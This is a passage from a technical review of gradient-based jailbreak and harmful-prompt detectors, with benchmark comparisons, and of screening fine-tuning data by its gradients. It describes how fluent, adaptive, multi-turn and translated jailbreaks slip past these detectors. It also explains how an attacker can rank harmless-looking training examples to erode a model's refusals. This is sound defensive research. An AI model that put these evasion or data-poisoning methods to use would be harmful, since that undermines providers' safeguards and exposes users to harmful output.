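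The resulting grid of ones and zeros is too large for a simple classifier. SafeQuant cuts the grid's columns into 16 blocks, sorts the rows in each block into 20 groups of similar rows, and keeps only each group's average. This leaves about 82,000 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two sets of labelled examples, then classifies the prompt as harmful or not. But the grouping method, K-means, numbers its groups arbitrarily. The groups must be in a consistent order for the classifier to compare prompts, and the published procedure doesn't specify one.

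SafeQuant did much better than GradSafe on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.71, but worse on XSTest, with 0.85 against 0.90. SafeQuant learns from thousands of labelled ToxicChat prompts, whereas the basic version of GradSafe uses four examples. A fairer comparison is with GradSafe-Adapt, which trains on the same half of ToxicChat as SafeQuant but reached only 0.725. The two papers may have used different XSTest prompts, since Padakandla and colleagues report a test set of about 300, not 450.

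They also tested SafeQuant on a jailbreak called WordGame, which replaces the harmful words in a request with innocent ones. They wrote 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts in this format, trained the classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. SafeQuant, now using Llama 3 8B, scored an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.23 for GradSafe.

Training and testing on the same template makes this an easy version of the problem, because a real attacker can use a template the classifier wasn't trained on. But the harmless prompts have the same format as the harmful ones, so SafeQuant can't have succeeded just by recognising the template. When Padakandla and colleagues left one of six categories of harm out of the training data, SafeQuant still classified prompts in that category with 86% to 97% accuracy.

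It is less clear that the gradient explains SafeQuant's performance. An ordinary text classifier trained on the same 960 prompts might have done as well, but the paper doesn't test one. Padakandla and colleagues also used WordGame to choose SafeQuant's settings, so the 0.80 may be too high. Accuracy changed erratically with those settings. It was 67% with 10 groups per block, 87% with 20 and 73% with 40.

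A control experiment complicates the idea that detection depends on the positions of large entries. In it, SafeQuant chose entries at random and kept their actual values. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.76 on ToxicChat and from 0.80 to 0.65 on WordGame, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 on WildJailbreak, a set of more varied jailbreaks. The control changed both which entries SafeQuant used and what it recorded about them, so it can't separate the two effects. But it suggests that the signal is spread widely enough for a random sample to capture much of it.

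### Adding a refusal

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, three researchers at Amazon, keep GradSafe's cosines but add another reply. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* pairs each prompt separately with "Sure" and "Sorry" and computes a gradient for each. It builds a harmful reference for each reply from 20 example prompts, half of them harmful, and flags a new prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds:

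score(Sure) > t(Sure) and score(Sorry) > t(Sorry)

Adding a condition can only remove alarms. If the test with "Sure" stayed the same, the new method couldn't raise more false alarms or catch more harmful prompts than GradSafe does. The results on XSTest fit this pattern, but those on ToxicChat don't.

| Test set | Detector | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 190 of 200 | 32 of 250 |
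| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 182 of 200 | 15 of 250 |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 243 of 366 | 79 of 4,717 |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 266 of 366 | 129 of 4,717 |

The paper's headline claim of 52% fewer false positives therefore applies to XSTest, while false positives on ToxicChat rose by 63%. The extra detections on ToxicChat must come from the new examples or thresholds, because adding "Sorry" can't produce them. Chiniya and colleagues say that the thresholds come from the 20 examples, but also describe choosing the thresholds from results on ToxicChat and XSTest. If they used the test sets to choose thresholds, the scores are somewhat optimistic.

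Some of their examples help show whether these detectors respond to the request or its wording. GradSafe flagged the harmless question "How do I whittle a knife?" but missed a version that added an intention to kill the user's sister. Gradient-Controlled Decoding flagged both. Chiniya and colleagues say it caught the threat because of the second reply, but adding a condition that a prompt must also meet to be flagged can't catch a prompt that the original test let through. Neither detector classified both questions correctly, even though the difference is obvious from the text.

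In tests with newer models, F1 on XSTest was 0.91 for Llama 3.2 3B and between 0.83 and 0.89 for three Qwen3 models, so the method isn't limited to Llama-2, at least for plain requests. The near-perfect result on AdvBench is weak evidence that the method works, because all 520 prompts in AdvBench are harmful and a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

When the detector flags a prompt, the system starts the answer with one or two refusal tokens, as in "Sorry, I can't", and lets the model continue. Chiniya and colleagues call this a guarantee of "first-token safety". Because the system chooses the opening words, the guarantee holds however randomly the model chooses the rest. It would also hold for a fine-tuned model, provided the detector still flagged the prompt and the attacker couldn't switch the system off.

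The guarantee covers only the opening of answers to flagged prompts. The detector missed 100 of the 366 toxic prompts in ToxicChat, and the model answers those normally. After a forced apology, the model still writes the rest of the answer, which can include the harmful content, as in Franco's example of a refusal followed by a list of manipulation tactics. A forced apology usually helps a great deal, but it didn't stop every attack on Guo and colleagues' damaged version of Llama 3.1. A provider could instead return a fixed refusal and stop there, which would guarantee a safe answer to every flagged prompt.

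The paper doesn't measure how often such continuations are harmful. The attack success rates it reports for the new method are pass rates, meaning the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed.

### Gradients on the prompt

A gradient on the weights describes how the loss would change if somebody altered the model and kept the prompt fixed, whereas a gradient on the prompt describes the effect of altering the prompt instead. Words can't change by small amounts, but a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can. GCG uses gradients of this kind to search for adversarial strings.

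The toy model shows how different the two gradients can be. It computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (0.5, −1), and replies "Sure" with probability p, which depends on z. The gradient on the weights is (p − 1) times the inputs, while the gradient on the inputs is (p − 1) times the weights.

| Prompt | Inputs | Gradient on the weights | Gradient on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful how-to question | (1, 2) | (−0.82, −1.64) | (−0.41, 0.82) |
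| C, harmless how-to question | (2, −1) | (−0.24, 0.12) | (−0.06, 0.12) |

The weight gradients point in different directions, so GradSafe's cosine could separate the two prompts. The input gradients point in exactly the same direction because both prompts go through the same weights, but the harmful question's gradient is about seven times as long. In a real network, the direction of the input gradient also varies from prompt to prompt, but comparing directions would be awkward. Weight gradients have the same shape for every prompt, whereas an input gradient has a separate list of entries for each token, and the tenth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the tenth token of another. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter both use the gradient's length instead.

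### How easily a small change restores refusal

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) is based on the observation that a jailbreak may only just succeed, so the model may comply with the exact prompt but refuse slightly altered versions. The model is not close to refusing a harmless question, so small changes to the question should make little difference.

Gradient Cuff samples ten answers to a prompt and looks for phrases such as "I cannot". It then computes what Hu and colleagues call the refusal loss:

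f = 1 − (share of the answers that contain a refusal)

Despite its name, the refusal loss f is high when the model complies. If f is below 0.5, the system rejects the prompt, because the model refuses it more often than not. Otherwise, the system checks how steeply f changes around the prompt.

Ordinary backpropagation can't do this, since sampling an answer and searching it for phrases aren't smooth operations. Gradient Cuff therefore adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token, samples ten more answers and records how f changes. It repeats this with ten different random vectors and combines the results into an estimated gradient:

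g = (1/P) Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Here x is the prompt's embeddings, uᵢ is a random vector with 4,096 entries, P = 10 is the number of vectors, and μ = 0.02 sets the size of the change. (The printed formula leaves out 1/P, but the reported lengths of g are consistent with an average.) Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if the length of g is above a threshold. The provider chooses this threshold so that the system rejects at most about 5% of a set of harmless prompts.

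If the model never refuses the original prompt but always refuses all ten altered versions, each change in f is −1 and the length of g is about 1,012. On Llama-2 7B Chat, the median length of g for GCG's adversarial strings was 1,013. So in about half of the cases, all ten random changes seem to have completely restored the refusal. These strings are very fragile, and Gradient Cuff catches nearly all of them.

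Hu and colleagues measured how much the gradient check adds to the simple test of whether the model usually refuses. They used six kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2 and Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weaker refusals. The figures include prompts that the detector let through but the model then refused.

| Result | Llama-2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused without the gradient check | 69.8% | 29.6% |
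| Jailbreaks refused with it | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused without the gradient check | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Harmless prompts refused with it | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The gradient check clearly helps, especially on Vicuna, but it works best on fragile attacks. On Vicuna, the system stopped 89% of GCG's strings, but only 57% of the prompts from tree search and 49% of those from AutoDAN, a program that evolves fluent jailbreaks. A fluent prompt can still work after small random changes, and f is then nearly flat.

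An attacker can also search for such prompts. When PAIR revised its prompts against Vicuna with Gradient Cuff in place, the share of prompts that the detector stopped fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. An adapted version of GCG, which looked for strings that still work after random changes, did no better than the original. It reduced the median gradient length on Vicuna from 876 to 636, still well above the threshold of 131.

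Checking for refusal phrases is a crude measure of an attack's success, because an answer without any of them counts as a success even if it's useless. Gradient Cuff still looks effective under a stricter measure, in which Llama Guard classifies the answers. It lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 42.5% without a defence to 11.7%.

### Finding the words that affect compliance

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), by the same three researchers, uses gradients to find the tokens in a prompt that most affect how likely the model is to comply, then weakens those tokens before the model answers. It does this to every prompt, so it doesn't need to classify prompts as harmful or harmless.

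It computes the loss on the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and uses backpropagation to get the gradient on each token's embedding. The length of that gradient is the token's influence:

influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ ln p(reply | prompt)‖

Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the most influential quarter of a prompt's tokens. It multiplied them by 0.5 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Vicuna.

Across six kinds of attack on Vicuna, this reduced the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%. Shrinking the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 55.0%, so the gradient helps find the right ones. The defence also made answers to ordinary requests somewhat worse. A judge model preferred Vicuna's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 77.2% of the time without the defence and 69.8% with it.

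The paper's text reports an average attack success rate of 24.3% for Gradient Cuff in the same experiment, but its detailed results for the six attacks average 40.8%. Token Highlighter's average was lower than both figures.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the average attack success rate from 14.2% to 46.3%, and one role-play template's rate from 5% to 85%. Hu and colleagues chose 0.3 to balance safety against answer quality. At that setting, attacks adapted to the defence did only a little better than the originals. On Vicuna, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points for GCG and about 4 for tree search. As with Gradient Cuff, fluent rewriting was hard to stop, and tree search still succeeded 38% of the time with a multiplier of 0.3.

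Influence also doesn't distinguish tokens that encourage compliance from tokens that discourage it. If a small change multiplies token i's embedding xᵢ by β, the log-probability of the reply changes by approximately

−(1 − β) × (xᵢ · ∇ᵢ ln p(reply | prompt))

This can be positive or negative, and the length of the gradient doesn't show which. A word such as "bomb" might have a strong influence because it makes the model more likely to refuse, so shrinking its embedding could make a harmful answer more likely. The approximation is rough for changes this large, but a version of Token Highlighter that used the dot product would at least select the right tokens.

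Hu and colleagues found that in GCG prompts, the tokens the gradient picked out were inside the adversarial string. In prompts from tree search, they included role-play and instructions to begin with "Sure". In plain requests, both harmful and harmless, they were mostly words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and question marks. In these examples, the gradient picked out how somebody was asking and gave little sign of whether the subject was dangerous. That is useful for weakening a jailbreak, but a detector of harmful requests would need more than this.

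### Direction, position or magnitude

According to GradSafe, its method works because harmful prompts paired with "Sure" push the weights in a shared direction. The other detectors that use weight gradients show that a detector can work without much of that direction. The results below are for Llama-2 7B Chat, except those for Gradient-Controlled Decoding, which its paper describes as averages over several models.

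| Detector | What it keeps of the gradient | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Signs and relative sizes | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | The same, for two replies | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| GradCoo | Relative sizes | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| SafeQuant | Positions of the largest entries | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SafeQuant's random control | Values at random positions | 0.76 | 0.79 |

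These categories overlap, because the relative sizes of a gradient's entries determine where the largest ones are. SafeQuant's results are therefore compatible with GradSafe's explanation, but they show that a detector doesn't need the entries' signs, which determine whether training on a prompt would strengthen or undo the effect of training on harmful prompts. Gradient Cuff gets a useful signal from a gradient's length alone, but that gradient is taken with respect to the prompt, so the result doesn't show what matters in a gradient with respect to the weights.

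GradCoo and SafeQuant may depend more on activations than on anything specific to gradients. A detector that drops the signs of gradient entries can't use the reversal of the error signal that helps GradSafe distinguish refused prompts from harmless ones. The size of each entry still depends on how strongly the model's activations respond to the prompt's subject and wording, and a provider could read those activations without computing a gradient.

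One comparison suggests reading activations might work about as well as reading gradients. Chiniya and colleagues list an F1 of 0.926 on XSTest for SCANS, which uses activations, and 0.917 for their own method. They calculated the SCANS figure from its published refusal rates without running it, so the difference means little. A more convincing experiment would train the same classifier on signs, absolute values, positions and activations in turn, using one model and one set of prompts. It would also need disguised requests, which XSTest lacks.

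## Independent tests on disguised requests, false alarms and cost

A detector of harmful requests should respond to what a prompt asks for. A harmful request should score above the threshold however it is worded, and a harmless prompt should score below it even if it is full of alarming words.

This requirement concerns the request, not the requester's purpose. A shopkeeper and a thief could send the same question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. GradSafe would compute the same gradient for both, because the gradient depends only on the model's weights, the prompt and the paired response. To treat the two users differently, a provider needs other information, such as a verified identity.

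Four later studies test some or all of this, though none is entirely neutral. Three come from teams that included their own detector in the comparison, and Minghong Fang, who co-wrote GradSafe, also co-wrote the fourth.

### The same kind of request in different disguises

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests from AdvBench with ten attacks. They measured how well each detector ranked the disguised requests above harmless prompts, some of which contained alarming words. The table gives GradSafe's AUC for seven of the attacks. Guessing would score 0.5.

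| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, evolved fluent prompts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TAP, tree search | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GCG, gibberish strings | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| SAA, strings found by random search | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| DrAttack, requests split into innocent parts | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
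| PAP, persuasive rewriting | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Average of all ten | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

On Llama-2, the model Xie and colleagues used to develop GradSafe, the figures range from 0.98 down to 0.25. The figures within each column would be about the same if GradSafe's score depended only on the request. An AUC below 0.5 means that the jailbreaks tended to score lower than the harmless prompts. On Vicuna, GradSafe rated the random-search strings safer than almost all the harmless prompts.

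AUC covers every threshold, so a badly chosen one can't explain these results. The attack GradSafe detects best on both Llama models is AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten role-play templates. One of GradSafe's two harmful reference prompts is also a jailbreak template, so part of that success may come from a shared style. An easy check would be to replace that reference with a plain request.

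### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared detectors on Llama 3 8B, using nine attacks. GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Success with no detector | GradSafe: pass rate | GradSafe: success | Gradient Cuff: pass rate | Gradient Cuff: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
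| Jailbreaks collected online | 7.8 | 59.9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| GCG | 13 | 77 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TAP | 13 | 58 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| LLM-Fuzzer, mutated templates | 49 | 58 | 45 | 48 | 36 |
| DrAttack | 10 | 42 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Requests in Bengali | 4.4 | 91.7 | 4.4 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| ActorAttack, multi-turn | 22.7 | 86.3 | 18.8 | 64.8 | 11.8 |
| X-Teaming, multi-turn | 91 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 64 |
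| Average | 23.7 | 64.0 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 14.8 |

GradSafe missed nearly 92% of the Bengali requests, but only 4.4% produced a fully harmful answer. That rate was the same without a detector, so it was low because of the model, not GradSafe.

Five of the attacks consist of fixed single messages, 1,615 in total, so every detector judged the same ones. GradSafe flagged about 604 of them, but the number that succeeded fell only from about 117 without a detector to about 115 with GradSafe. Unless the model's answers changed a lot between runs, nearly all the prompts GradSafe flagged would have failed anyway.

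This is consistent with jailbreaks weakening GradSafe's signal by removing the refusal. It is a serious problem for a safeguard, because a detector adds protection only by catching prompts that the model would answer. Gradient Cuff cut the 117 successes to about 32.

The nine attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time on average against Gradient Cuff, close to the 13.5% for the best detector in the comparison, GuardReasoner, a language model trained to reason about a prompt before judging it. But Gradient Cuff also wrongly flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, the highest false positive rate in the comparison, and a provider would find it hard to justify blocking that many everyday requests.

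The averages weight each attack equally, whether it has 1,000 prompts or 100. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming generate new prompts in response to the system under attack, so their results vary from run to run. X-Teaming's success rate rose from 91% to 95% with GradSafe in place, but this is probably noise.

GradSafe did even worse on Vicuna 13B, which has weaker refusals than Llama 3. Its average pass rate was 99.5%, and attack success fell only from 64.9% to 63.9%. The threshold may be part of the problem. Xie and colleagues chose 0.25 for Llama-2, whereas Sheta and colleagues found the best threshold for Llama 3.1 in one of their tests was about 0.02. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, and the AUC of 0.38 on the smaller Vicuna model suggests no threshold would help much there.

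### Requests spread over a conversation

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the user's messages one at a time, or in overlapping groups, and took the highest score as the conversation's score. The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people.

GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98 on groups of three messages when tested against 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated on subjects such as cooking and travel. Its AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The threshold that worked best on the generated conversations flagged 8.7% of them, but 90.9% of the real ones.

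Some of those alarms may have been justified, because the WildChat sample included jailbreak templates labeled harmless. The conversations were also longer, and taking the highest score gives a long conversation more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless message had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a seven-message conversation would have a 30% chance of at least one. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a false positive rate of 90.9%.

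GradSafe worked better when it scored each message separately than when it grouped them, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.74 for the whole history at once. Scoring messages separately still caught only 51% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the real harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues suggest that innocent messages dilute the harmful signal, but this can't be a general rule, because scoring the whole history gave the best result on Qwen2.5 7B, an AUC of 0.59.

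The results were worse for Crescendo, an automated attack that opens with an innocent question and narrows the subject until the model writes something harmful. For the 149 successful attacks, GradSafe's AUC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three.

Another 51 Crescendo runs crashed, and for those the researchers kept the original harmful request as a single plain message. Adding these 51 raised the single-message AUC from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUC of about 0.83 for the plain requests alone. The disguised and plain requests used harmful goals from the same collection, the same model and the same harmless conversations, so comparing 0.50 with 0.83 is a fairly direct measure of how much the disguise matters.

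The comparison puts GradSafe at a disadvantage because the detector received only the user's messages. In a Crescendo attack, the user may never state the harmful request, and most of the harm appears in the model's replies. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier given the same messages, did even worse, with an AUC between 0.14 and 0.19. A detector that reads only the user's side of a conversation may have too little information.

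Sheta and colleagues tested three fixes to the detector on the human-written attacks: subtracting a score for the context, removing gradient directions typical of harmless conversations, and building the reference gradient from conversations. None performed better than the unmodified detector.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

GradSafe does better at avoiding false alarms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. A detector might wrongly flag a request for a bomb-shaped cake, for example.

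| Detector | False alarms on ordinary prompts | False alarms on alarming harmless prompts | GCG attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5% | 12% | 90% |
| HSF, a classifier that reads activations | 5% | 32% | 38% |
| SelfDefend, a language model as judge | 4% | 55% | 99% |

The alarming words roughly doubled the false alarms from both gradient detectors, but a detector that mostly matched words would have done far worse, as SelfDefend did. Giving GradSafe examples of harmless prompts with alarming words lowered its false positive rate only from 9% to 8%, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 71% to 67%.

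In the 2025 benchmark, GradSafe wrongly flagged only about 3% of the OR-Bench prompts, but it also missed 64% of the attacks. This makes the low false alarm rate less impressive, because a detector that flags few prompts of any kind will raise few false alarms.

### Delay and memory

A detector also has to be fast enough to run on every prompt. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the computing resources used by several detectors and a new one of their own on Llama 3 8B. The pass rates in the table are averages over six attacks, and the false positive rates are averages over four sets of harmless prompts: ordinary instructions, school mathematics, programming tasks and OR-Bench.

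| Detector | Added delay | Extra memory | Pass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 3.2 s | 50.6 GB | 62.9% | 0.9% |
| Gradient Cuff | 39.8 s | 1.8 GB | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 27.8 s | 29.3 GB | 7.6% | 99.2% |
| GuardReasoner, before the answer | 11.9 s | 15.3 GB | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| SelfGrader | 0.8 s | 0.6 GB | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The model took 0.86 seconds per prompt without a detector, and GradSafe's check took almost four times as long. Gradient Cuff is slow because it may have to sample 110 answers before accepting a prompt.

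GradSafe's memory use depends on the size of the gradient, which has one entry per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, the gradient takes up 16 GB, as much as the model itself. The measured 50.6 GB is about three times that, presumably because the program also stores the reference gradient and intermediate results. A more efficient program could probably discard most of the gradient while computing it, since GradSafe uses only about 8% of the slices. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full gradient would take up 2,000 GB.

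The delays also depend on the hardware. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used graphics cards with 48 GB of memory, so GradSafe and the model could not fit together on one card. On the more powerful cards that Wang and colleagues used, most detectors added no more than about half a second, though Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner were again the slowest.

Token Highlighter alters every prompt instead of classifying it, so neither a false positive rate nor a pass rate really fits it, and its false positive rate of 99.2% should not be taken literally. A better measure of its harm to users would be how much it worsens the answers to ordinary requests.

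### Asking the model for a grade

SelfGrader needs no gradients. It asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is, then looks at how likely the model considers each possible grade. It averages the grades, weighted by these probabilities, and does the same with a second question about how benign the prompt is. On a scale from 0 to 9, the final score is

score = ½ × (malicious grade + 9 − benign grade)

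Suppose the model puts a 90% probability on a malicious grade of 8 and 10% on a grade of 2. The overall malicious grade is the weighted average, 7.4. If the benign grade is 3, the final score is 6.7, which is above the halfway point of 4.5, so SelfGrader blocks the prompt. In the main experiment, grades ran from 0 to 100, and SelfGrader kept only the 20 most likely grades for each question.

Both questions come with examples of graded prompts. Without these examples, the pass rate rose from 2.5% to 70.3%. Leaving out the question about whether a prompt is benign raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%.

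This makes GradSafe's win over Llama-2's one-word verdicts on XSTest look less impressive, because Xie and colleagues gave Llama-2 no examples to guide those verdicts. SelfGrader and GradSafe also both use Llama 3 8B here, and asking the model a better question works far better than reading its gradient.

SelfGrader's own figures may understate its pass rate, though. On jailbreaks collected online, the rate was 1.3% when it kept the 20 most likely grades, but between 7.5% and 8.5% when it kept 10, 40, 60, 80 or all of them. The main experiment uses the best setting, 20, on the same prompts. On Vicuna 13B, where SelfGrader had to use the shorter scale, 55% of those jailbreaks got through. These rates are all below GradSafe's 62.9% on Llama 3, but another team should repeat the test before a provider relies on the 2.5%.

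### Conflicting results for Gradient Cuff

The two benchmarks of Llama 3 8B agree closely on most attacks, partly because they seem to use the same prompts. Their attack success rates without a detector are almost identical. But their results for Gradient Cuff differ widely on ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack that approaches its goal through related, less suspicious questions. Wang and colleagues report a pass rate of 64.8%, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues report 0.3%.

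A stricter threshold in the second study doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it should have reduced the pass rate on every attack. The pass rates on GCG are 14% in both studies, and those on the Bengali requests are 15% and 16%. The false positive rate on OR-Bench is also about 10% in both. False alarms on AlpacaEval do seem to support a stricter threshold, at 24.1% in the second study compared with 8.3% in the first. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the 0.3% is an average of four runs that barely differed.

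The text of the conversations is a more likely cause. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, reads only text and doesn't depend on the model it protects. Its pass rate on ActorAttack is 99.5% in the first study and 0% in the second. The second study's figure also varies with the protected model, from 0% for Llama 3 to 41% for Vicuna and 100% for Qwen2.5, although the paper describes the prompts as the same for every model. Perhaps the detector's input included the model's replies, which would differ between models, or the researchers joined the messages in different ways. Neither figure for Gradient Cuff is a reliable measure of how it handles conversations.

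Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report conflicting results for Gradient Cuff. In one test it caught 90% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 with 5% false alarms, but in another its AUC on that attack was only 0.57. The first result implies an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same data. The two tests used different harmless prompts, but even the 12% false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming would imply an AUC of about 0.79 or more. The lower figure may come from using the gradient's length alone, without Gradient Cuff's first step, which rejects prompts that the model usually refuses.

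### Tests on a 2026 model

Most of these results come from open models released in 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested a model from 2026, Qwen3.5 9B, but the results provide little evidence about gradient detectors, because GradSafe ran out of memory and Gradient Cuff let through every attack and every harmless prompt.

That result is strange, because the attacks succeeded only 0.1% of the time without a detector. If the model was refusing them, Gradient Cuff's first step should have rejected most of them without needing a gradient. That step looks for stock refusal phrases, so it may have missed refusals that the newer model worded differently or put after a passage of reasoning. In that case, the list of phrases was outdated, and a new list might fix the problem.

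The evidence on gradient detectors therefore comes from small open models, and it includes no usable result for a model from 2026. The leading companies' models are much larger and have had far more safety training, which might make the refusal signal in their gradients stronger or different. Only those companies can test this, because nobody else has the weights.

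## Screening fine-tuning data by its gradients

Gradient-based screening suits customers' training files better than it suits prompts, because each training example already includes a reply and fine-tuning would use its gradient to update the weights. A provider can also spend an hour checking a file, whereas a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds.

### From a training step to a score

The rule for how a training step on one example changes the loss on another takes two lines to derive. Write θ for the model's weights and L(z; θ) for its loss on example z. A training step on z moves the weights to

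θ′ = θ − η ∇L(z; θ)

where ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on any other example h changes almost in a straight line:

L(h; θ′) ≈ L(h; θ) + ∇L(h; θ) · (θ′ − θ) = L(h; θ) − η ∇L(h; θ) · ∇L(z; θ)

Let h be a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. If the gradients for z and h have a positive dot product, training on z makes that answer more likely, whatever z is about.

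The toy model from earlier shows how harmless examples can differ in this respect. Prompt A is the harmful how-to question, whose gradient for the reply "Sure" is (−0.82, −1.64). Each row below gives a harmless question that a customer might pair with "Sure", and the learning rate is again 0.1.

| Training example | Inputs | Gradient | Dot product with A's gradient | Change in the loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
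| How-to question, neutral subject | (2, 0) | (−0.54, 0) | 0.44 | −0.044 |
| How-to question, plainly harmless subject | (2, −1) | (−0.24, 0.12) | 0 | 0 |
| Less of a how-to question, same subject | (1, −1) | (−0.18, 0.18) | −0.15 | +0.015 |

A text filter would pass all three. The first makes the model more likely to comply with A, the second has no effect, and the third slightly strengthens the refusal. A provider that dropped only the first would end up with a safer model.

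The rule's errors add up over a long training run, so a score computed once at the start is only an approximation.

### The harmless examples that do the most damage

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used this rule to explain why harmless data weakens refusals. They removed anything openly harmful from Alpaca and Dolly, the two collections of everyday instructions that had damaged models in the 2023 experiments. They then searched the rest for the 100 examples most likely to break Llama-2 7B Chat.

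Their reference was the average gradient of ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer. They scaled every gradient to the same magnitude because raw dot products gave short replies higher scores. They used only the first ten tokens of each reply, where a refusal usually appears.

Ranking by similarity to this reference didn't work. On Dolly, the 100 most similar examples did less damage than 100 random ones, and the 100 least similar did a great deal. He and colleagues fixed this by also computing a reference from the same ten requests with safe answers, and subtracting:

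score(z) = g(z) · g(harmful) − g(z) · g(safe)

An example with two-entry gradients shows why this helps. Suppose the harmful reference is (0.8, 0.6) and the safe one is (0.8, −0.6). The first entry represents what the two kinds of answer share, such as the subject of the request, and the second represents the choice between complying and refusing.

| Training example's gradient | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to safe answers | Difference |
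|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | −1 | 0.72 |

Similarity to harmful answers ranks the first example highest, although training on it would raise the likelihood of a refusal and a harmful answer equally. It ranks the third example lowest, although training on it would make a refusal much less likely and a harmful answer only a little less likely. Whether the model refuses depends on the relative likelihood of the two answers, and the difference between the two similarities predicts how training would change this.

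The table shows the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the most harmful of five grades.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 most similar to harmful answers | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 least similar to harmful answers | 53.1% | 47.9% |
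| 100 with the highest difference | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest difference | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 with the most similar activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The paper's main figure of more than 70% comes from matching activations, which needs no gradients. That method did worse on Dolly, though, and it ranked a set of school mathematics problems backwards. Its top 100 led to an attack success rate of 18.3% and its bottom 100 to 47.3%. The gradient score ranked those problems in the right order, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. Training on either set of 100 improved the model's mathematics, by 2.6 points for the top and 0.8 for the bottom.

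A provider can choose safe data from the bottom of this ranking, but an attacker can use the same ranking to pick the examples that most weaken safety. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights. Fine-tuning on examples that He and colleagues chose with Llama-2 7B raised the attack success rate to 43.3% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and to 48.8% on Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%.

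Many of the most damaging examples were lists or mathematics. When He and colleagues rewrote the replies in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. So the score responds to form as well as content. The form itself does damage here, perhaps because a model that has learned to start its replies with "1." is less likely to start with "I cannot". Reacting to form would be a fault in a detector of harmful prompts, but it can be right in a data filter, which has to predict what training will do to the model.

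Guo and colleagues found that choosing safe data by its gradients helps less when a provider trains every weight of a newer model.

### Compressing the gradients of a million examples

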